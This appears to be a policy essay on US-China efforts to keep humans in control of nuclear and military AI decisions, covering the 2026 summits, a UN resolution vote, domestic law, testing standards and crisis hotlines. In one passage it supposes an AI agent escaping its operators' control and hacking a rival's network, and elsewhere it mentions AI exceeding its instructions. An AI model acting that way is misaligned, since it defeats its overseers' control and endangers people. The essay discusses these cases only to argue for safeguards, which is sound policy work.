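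In July, Reuters reported plans for the first official US-China talks on AI since Trump's return to office, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side (Asia Times, 2026). The plans went ahead even though China test-fired a missile into the Pacific the same month, only the third such test since the 1980s by Perry World House's count.

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, now handle AI as well as tariffs. When they met in New York before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Having the same officials handle both subjects makes it easier to trade a concession on one for a concession on the other, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the talks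 on AI. Neither man commands nuclear forces or the officers who watch for missile launches.

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

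Lonergan classes both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the danger of accidental escalation. They don't restrict any technology or provide for verification or enforcement, so they are not arms control. They could still help if, for instance, a Chinese AI agent escaped its operators' control and broke into an American network, and Beijing wanted to explain before Washington concluded it was under attack. But they would do little to show whether either country was keeping a promise about nuclear command.

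A third agreement may matter more for a nuclear crisis. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported that the two militaries promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but listed this separately from the eight agreed outcomes. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. In 2022, China cancelled military contacts before anything else, and a signed memorandum would not prevent it from doing so again.

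The rest of the summit concerned trade and drugs. The two governments backed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years. They extended their truce on other tariffs by only two months. China put export controls on two more fentanyl chemicals, and joint police work had led to dozens of arrests in recent drug cases. No public account suggests that either side offered any of this in exchange for a promise about AI.

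The Chinese readout of the summit said the two countries affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan sees an echo of Lima in this wording. It is broader than the Lima wording because it covers all AI, but it no longer names a decision that a human must make, and it is hard to say what would breach such a general statement. Xi's opening remarks, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), referred to keeping the "development" of AI under human control, which could apply to research laboratories as easily as to missile forces. The week before the summit, American and Chinese experts had urged their governments to adopt more detailed safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

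Sarah Kreps of Cornell University explained the modest result to ABC News by saying that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but each also sees AI as a way to beat the other, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and he ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

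The first of these versions would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while the other two would apply only to large operations. All three go beyond Lima by covering conventional weapons. A nuclear strike would surely count as a major military action, but involvement is a weaker standard than control, since an officer who simply approves what the software recommends is still involved.

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not contain the agreement Bessent described. It reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it does not mention military or nuclear uses of AI. It presents the statement as Xi's view rather than an agreement, although it does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

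The simplest explanation is that the presidents talked about military AI, agreed in general terms, and left their officials to describe the conversation as they liked. Bessent had a reason to make it sound substantial, and Beijing may have wanted to avoid a specific commitment on weapons it is still developing. The two governments had already attached different meanings to "strategic stability" in May. After Lima, by contrast, anyone could compare the American and Chinese statements. Until the governments publish matching statements, Bessent's account is evidence of what Washington thinks it heard, and a poor basis for accusing Beijing of a breach.

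Xi also told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions. According to the Chinese readout, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. The Chinese readout from Lima attributes the same assurance to Biden, so Trump made no new concession, at least in public, in exchange for Xi's words on AI.

Bessent also claimed that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, saying that human involvement in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". This is Kerry's 2021 position applied to weapons, and it has the same weakness, because an issue can be kept separate from the rivalry only if both governments want it to be. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

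China went ahead with the summit three days after the new restrictions, and Xi still talked about human control, which modestly supports Bessent. But Beijing had other reasons to hold the meeting, as it was hosting leaders from around the Pacific that week, and four days is too short to judge a promise that may have to last for decades. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' view that the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington would test the improvement in relations.

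Chips may also be losing their value as leverage. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

### The declaration with Russia

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day. Their joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents repeat the 2022 sentence against nuclear war and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

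The declaration does not mention AI. The three leaders could easily have included the sentence from Lima, since their governments have separately endorsed human involvement in nuclear decisions and two of the presidents had discussed AI that day. Russia's objection to writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements may have kept it out, or perhaps nobody proposed it. Either way, leaders who were friendly enough to issue a joint declaration on oil and courts did not extend the AI promise to a third country. The planned dialogue on nuclear risks could take up AI later, but the declaration sets no date or agenda for it.

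No further statement on AI and nuclear weapons appears to have followed by 5 December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they must settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

### Where the promises came from

The table compares public statements on AI and nuclear weapons with the state of relations and of other cooperation at the time.

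| Date | Relations | Other cooperation | Statements on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Tense | Climate talks continue; Wang warns that they depend on wider relations | None jointly |
| August 2022 | Crisis over Taiwan | China cancels three military channels and suspends five other kinds of cooperation | None jointly; the US makes the promise with Britain and France that month |
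| November 2023 | Improving | Military and drug talks resume; AI talks follow | None jointly |
| November 2024 | Fairly stable | More than 20 channels open | Matching American and Chinese sentences on nuclear decisions |
| April–May 2025 | Tariff conflict, then a truce | Trade disrupted; China restricts rare earths | Lima statement apparently neither repeated nor withdrawn |
| Autumn 2025 | Improving | Deal on trade, rare earths and fentanyl | Each restates the principle without the other |
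| May 2026 | Warm | Boards of trade and investment; more military contact | None jointly; the US repeats its own promise at the NPT conference |
| September 2026 | Warm | AI dialogue and incident channel; military memorandum planned; tariffs and fentanyl | Chinese readout on AI in general |
| November 2026 | Warm, with new chip restrictions | Trade deal unfinished; nuclear risk dialogue promised with Russia | Bessent on major military actions; Chinese readout on AI in general |

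Relations and cooperation rose and fell together for most of this period, so the order of events alone is not enough to separate their effects. We can still ask which explanation of the promises best fits the details.

Both governments may have wanted human control anyway. The United States had promised it in 2022, and a national security memorandum in October 2024 prohibited American agencies from using AI to remove humans from nuclear decisions. Jake Sullivan saw no imminent risk of nuclear decisions being handed to AI even when he announced the Lima statement. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage strategic stability. A shared interest would explain why the promise survived the tariff conflict and why each government has repeated it alone, but not why China waited until November 2024 to make it jointly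 with the United States.

Summits help explain the timing. Presidents like to have something to announce, and this promise required neither of them to give up a weapon or a programme. Biden was also about to leave office, and Lima was his last chance to put a Chinese commitment on record. But a summit was not enough by itself. American and Chinese presidents met in person seven times between Bali in 2022 and Shenzhen in 2026, and they published matching sentences about nuclear weapons only at Lima.

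The remaining possibility is that cooperation produced the promise. The best evidence comes from Lima, where the White House introduced the passage as "building on" the AI talks and the United Nations resolutions, and the Chinese ministry used the words "on this basis". Diplomats choose such phrases partly out of politeness, but people who had spent months discussing AI risks would have found it easier to agree on a sentence, especially since reopened military channels had made contact between the two governments routine again.

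This suggests that talks about AI itself contributed, but there is much less sign that cooperation on climate, drugs or trade did. Climate was a rare area of cooperation in 2021 and was still on both governments' lists of shared work at Lima, but the Chinese accounts of the 2026 meetings in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen do not mention it. The language on human control lasted longer than the cooperation on climate. Cooperation on drugs stopped in the Taiwan crisis, restarted after Woodside and then became part of a tariff deal, so it looks more like a result of good relations and something to bargain with than a support for promises on other issues.

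The most plausible explanation is that the two governments made the promise because neither wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons, and made it in Lima because their presidents were meeting there. The earlier talks on AI probably helped them agree on wording. Trade and drugs may have helped bring about the meeting, but that is a much smaller role than sustaining the promise.

Outsiders learn little about either military when these statements are repeated, because a government that is quietly testing software it ought not to use will, when asked, give the same assurance as one that keeps humans in charge of nuclear decisions. None of the statements rules out the decision support that Lonergan counts among AI's military advantages.

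The period also does not show whether a joint promise on AI would survive a major dispute over Taiwan, which would be the most important test. Beijing says that Taiwan could put the entire relationship in jeopardy. When China cut its contacts with the United States over Taiwan in August 2022, the two countries had made no joint promise on AI. They have since quarrelled over tariffs and chips, but not on the same scale.

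## What can hold the promise when relations are bad

A crisis over Taiwan would probably close many of the channels that Washington and Beijing have reopened since 2023. The promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions would then need support that neither government could withdraw to punish the other. National laws and pressure from states without nuclear weapons could provide some of it. Governments could also write the promise so that keeping it requires little contact with a rival.

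### American law

A domestic law binds a government even when its relations with rivals are bad. If Congress banned machines from launching nuclear weapons, a trade war or a failed summit would not lift the ban. Congress can also examine systems that foreign inspectors cannot, because members of the armed services committees and their security-cleared staff serve the same country as the people they oversee.

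The earlier game shows what such oversight could add. A state that secretly adopts a tempting AI tool while its rival holds back gains 2 per period. Suppose domestic overseers discover the breach with probability d in each period, and discovery costs the leaders responsible F, through lost office, prosecution or a cancelled budget. The breach does not pay if

dF ≥ 2.

If a breach has an even chance of discovery, a penalty of 4 is enough to deter it. This condition does not depend on the discount factor or the rival's chance of discovering the breach, so a collapse in relations would not weaken the deterrent. The same law would restrain a government that suspected its rival of cheating, because matching a breach gains only 1 per period.

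American law falls well short of this. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 declares a policy but carries no penalty. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) notes that members of both parties had earlier introduced bills to prevent launches by AI. One of them, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, would have barred federal spending on launches by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control". Such a ban has force because officials who knowingly violate it can be prosecuted. Congress did not pass the bill, and Guerra (2025) was still urging lawmakers to write human involvement into federal law.

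The other American commitments are executive policy, which a president can change without a vote. RSIS attributes much of the change in US policy on AI and nuclear weapons since the Lima statement to the change of administration. The Trump administration nevertheless repeated the Biden-era human-in-the-loop sentence in 2026. That is the best evidence that the American promise has support in both parties, although repeating the sentence was easy because no general is asking the president to drop it.

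A binding law would have limits too. A later Congress could repeal it, and a president could argue that it intruded on the powers of the commander in chief. No court would settle that argument during a nuclear crisis. Congress would also find it much harder to restrict decision support, which the military already uses. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

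### The domestic price of a treaty

A treaty would be harder to abandon than a policy statement, but the Senate would have to approve it. Perry World House counts domestic politics among the obstacles to any agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, citing *The Ratification Premium* by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018). They argue that a president with a dovish reputation has to make larger concessions at home for arms control than a hawkish one, because hawks can demand other defence policies in return for their support. While Barack Obama sought votes for New START in 2010, his administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.

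A treaty on human control might require an awkward concession of this kind. Senators who disliked it could ask for more money to modernise nuclear command, and some of that money would buy the AI decision support that worries analysts most. Donald Trump could probably win approval with fewer concessions than a Democrat. But any president would struggle to win it during a confrontation with China, when a vote for the treaty would look like a favour to Beijing, much as a vote for SALT II would have looked like a favour to Moscow after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

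An ordinary law avoids part of this difficulty because it gives China nothing. Opponents could still object that the United States was limiting its own options, but this objection is weak if nobody wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons.

Restraint that a country adopts alone has a diplomatic drawback, however. The Diplomat argued in July 2024 that Washington's unilateral declarations put Beijing in a delicate position, because agreeing would have made it look as though the United States had talked China into a promise that required nothing new of Washington. This did not stop Xi Jinping from accepting the sentence in Lima four months later. A state that has already bound itself cannot trade the same restraint for a rival's concessions, but it also has no reason to drop the restraint when the rival stops offering anything in return.

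### China and Russia

Neither China nor Russia appears to have published a law or military regulation that limits AI in nuclear command. Their public statements support human control in general terms, and outsiders do not know what orders their forces have.

The Communist Party's interest in its own power may protect human control in China better than a published rule would. Lonergan notes that China sees AI's security risks partly as risks to the regime and the Party. A system that could fire missiles without an order from the leadership would weaken the Party's command of the armed forces. The Party's interest in keeping that command would last through a quarrel with Washington, and might grow stronger if leaders feared a rival could hack the system.

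It does not extend to AI that advises commanders. Yuan (2026), a survey of Chinese thinking, reports the view that generative AI can provide "core technological support" for producing information that supports decisions and for improving awareness of a changing battlefield. According to AsiaOne, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in February 2026 that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

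China has an administrative advantage in that its foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI as well as nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI. Chinese diplomats who understand both fields might find it easier to keep a nuclear promise separate from a dispute over commercial AI. At the 2026 summits, however, the two governments gave much of the AI work to economic officials.

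Russia is harder to assess because it affirms human control but may still have the semi-automatic Perimeter system in service. In both countries, a few leaders could change the rules in secret, with no committee of an independent legislature to approve or expose the change.

### The vote at the United Nations

States without nuclear weapons have tried to turn the promises into an international expectation. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which Mexico had proposed. It "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear powers that have not yet done so to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to inform other states about these policies voluntarily, as far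 as national security allows.

Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, despite the word "demands". Mexico's delegate stressed that the draft created no new mechanism or process and had no effect on the UN budget, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other nuclear-armed states abstained, according to RSIS (2026). The table shows how each nuclear-armed state voted and the reasons it gave publicly.

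| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | Explained their votes jointly and repeated their own commitment to human control |
| Russia | Against | None apparent; elsewhere it objects to "meaningful human control" as legally undefined |
| Israel | Against | None apparent; it explained votes on other nuclear resolutions |
| North Korea | Against | None apparent; it objected to passages about itself in other resolutions |
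| China | Abstained | None apparent |
| India | Abstained | Humans will take nuclear decisions, but key concepts lack a common meaning and AI could improve nuclear command |
| Pakistan | Abstained | None apparent; it explained votes on other nuclear resolutions |

India, which gave the fullest explanation, said that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained for a similar reason, saying that a text should balance AI's risks against its opportunities. Some supporters also had doubts. Switzerland thought the resolution did not address the particular problems of human control over nuclear weapons and could have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

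Governments that promise human control voted against a resolution that demands it, possibly because of its wording. The Western promise covers actions "critical" to a nuclear decision, whereas the resolution covers command systems as a whole. The resolution also asks governments to explain how they put the principle into practice, which they have avoided doing. The United States raised a broader objection to a separate resolution on military AI, which it supported in 2024 and opposed in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about "creating a global governance regime". That statement did not concern the nuclear resolution, but it suggests that Washington's dislike of outside supervision played a part in the nuclear vote.

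Mexico had softened its draft to attract more support. Egypt regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers had still "elected to turn their back". The concessions weakened the resolution without winning the vote of any nuclear power.

The vote also bears on whether restraint depends on good relations. The United States, Russia and North Korea all opposed the resolution while relations between Russia and the West were very bad, and many of the United States' friends supported it. The main division was between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* counts this division and great-power rivalry among the resolution's main limitations.

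The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, but there appear to be no reports of a vote on a successor resolution by early December. In October the United Nations launched a wider initiative on military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

### Whether outside pressure changes conduct

Pressure from other states is useful because no single rival can withdraw it. If China and the United States stopped talking, Mexico could still ask both of them every year how they keep humans in control. A government would also find it more embarrassing to renounce a promise it had repeated in front of more than a hundred other governments.

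The Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences are a modest example of this. They prompted the joint Western promise of 2022 and the American, French and Russian statements of 2026. The 2026 conference ended in May without agreeing on a final document, the third in a row to do so, even though its chair had cut the draft back to what Perry World House calls the treaty's "most basic principles". The statements remain on record because no government needed the others' consent to make them.

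But the conferences have led to little action. We know of no nuclear power that has removed an AI tool from its command system, or declined to buy one, because of a UN vote. The parallel talks on autonomous weapons are not encouraging either. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened an agreement so much that it left open whether any future rules would be binding.

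States without nuclear weapons have had more influence when they had something to withhold. In 1995 the nuclear powers wanted them to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently. Alongside the extension, the parties called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests to be completed by 1996, and negotiators finished it that year. Because the extension was permanent, states without nuclear weapons could not use it as leverage again. The American delegate told the UN in November 2025 that the United States was not pursuing ratification of the test ban. For AI in nuclear command, the nuclear powers have no comparable decision pending that needs everyone else's agreement.

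In the most recent appeal, on 4 December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. The parties, meeting in New York for their first review conference, also warned of the risks of using AI in command and early-warning systems. Speakers at a related forum argued that AI could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and calm a crisis (Karim, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). The treaty has 75 parties, and 46 other countries attended the conference as observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it (WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

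Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the conference had influenced nuclear powers even so. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened its law on compensation for victims. The timing suggests a link, but those affected include British and French citizens, who can press for such measures at home. Paying compensation for old tests also doesn't weaken a country's current forces. A limit on AI that helps officers assess an attack would be a much bigger request.

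Outside pressure therefore seems most likely to help where restraint already serves the national interest. It can discourage a leader from openly renouncing human control over launches. It can do little about a secret program, because Mexico and South Africa know even less than the United States and China do about what systems run in a rival's warning centre.

### The Brookings and Perry World House proposals

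Stronger promises would need clearer terms. In the SIPRI paper *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su and Chernavskikh (2025) argue for going beyond the "human in the loop" and setting red lines for both the type and extent of AI integration.

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed measures for the United States and China in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or other strategically important infrastructure, and that Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems.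 Jiang also proposes protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

The ban on autonomous cyberattacks is the most useful addition. A country has some chance of noticing an intrusion into its own warning centre, whereas it cannot see the software in a rival's. Its experts would still struggle to tell whether a person had ordered the attack or a program had exceeded its instructions, so compliance could be only partly checked. The ban would also ease the fear of losing contact with the nuclear forces, which is a main reason for automating.

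In its project, Perry World House looks for measures that Beijing, various possible leaders in Washington and other nuclear powers might accept, and hopes to use the momentum of AI diplomacy while traditional arms control is stuck. It considers two common objections overstated. An agreement could stay relevant for years even though AI changes quickly, because militaries adopt it slowly. Private companies' large role in developing the technology also means that some testing practices are already public, and governments could refer to those in an agreement more easily than to classified programs.

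These points are reasonable, though the first depends on how fast nuclear forces are changing. If AI is already integral to US Strategic Command's work, an agreement may come after the main choices about decision support have been made. The second point applies better to general testing methods than to the test results for a particular warning system, which both militaries would keep secret.

A crisis would also affect the two approaches differently. Except for the hotline and the shared definition, the Brookings paper proposes rules that a government could follow alone. The Perry World House approach relies on momentum, which a quarrel can stop, so it may be better for obtaining a promise than for keeping one. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is the obvious precedent. It came out of wider talks on AI but contained no condition that those talks continue. Future texts could state expressly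 that the promise remains in force if a dialogue stops.

Another suggestion, published in Breaking Defense (2025), is that Trump and Xi bring other nuclear powers into their countries' promise and have officials work out how to carry it out and verify it. A government that abandoned the promise to punish one rival would then also break its word to the others. Agreeing on the wording would be difficult because Russia dislikes the term "meaningful human control", and the three-power declaration in Shenzhen left out AI.

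### Definitions, tests and crisis lines

A shared definition would be hard to suspend because it does not depend on continued meetings. Two governments might agree, for instance, that human control requires a person to see evidence from at least two separate sources before approving a launch. Either could later reinterpret or ignore the definition, but it could gain little by claiming not to understand it. Clear terms would also make an honest misunderstanding over what counts as a breach less likely.

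Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese experts in its dialogue decided to build parallel glossaries, with each team defining the terms for itself. This helps each side understand what the other means, and the knowledge stays useful if the dialogue ends. But the decision to write two lists also suggests that the experts were far from a single text that governments could sign.

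Testing standards could be almost as durable if each country tested its own systems, because each would gain from finding faults even if its rival tested nothing. Suppose, hypothetically, that a warning program mistakes something harmless for an attack once a year, and a second program that checks every alarm repeats one in a thousand of those errors. A false alarm would get past both about once in a thousand years. If both programs had learned from the same data, the second might repeat one error in ten, and a false alarm would get past both about once a decade. A published standard could require developers to measure how often two systems make the same mistake, without revealing what either system looks for.

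Such a standard would not prove compliance, since a country could publish it and skip the tests. Joint tests or exchanges of results would be more reassuring, but they would require visits, meetings and access that a government could cancel. Such arrangements tend to break down in a confrontation, as Russia's refusal of New START inspections shows. A sensible agreement would therefore require each government to test on its own and treat any exchange as an extra.

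Crisis channels are the easiest part to suspend, but they matter most when relations are worst. AsiaOne cites doubts from Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. Jiang's hotline is meant for automated exchanges that could escalate before people have time to step in, but it would not help if officers lacked permission to answer it.

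Governments could improve the odds by deciding in advance what an officer may say. If both sides had agreed on the form of a short message, an officer could report that an AI system had malfunctioned, or that an operation was unauthorised, without a new decision from the leadership. The governments could also send test messages every day, so that silence would be noticeable. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep notifying Washington of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement even after it suspended New START, so a narrow exchange of technical facts can outlast a much larger arrangement.

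The Arms Control Association has suggested technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Each country could install firebreaks in its own systems, and unlike a hotline, they would work even if the other side did not answer. They would make an accident less likely, although a rival could not easily confirm that they existed.

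Adding meetings can make sense even if one side may later cancel them. A government that wants to show anger looks for something visible and easy to give up, and it can cancel a dialogue on AI while keeping the promise itself. In 2022, however, China cancelled military channels too. Washington and Beijing could reduce the risk of losing the crisis line by keeping it under a separate agreement and having duty officers run it without ministers, so that closing it would send a weaker political message than cancelling the talks.
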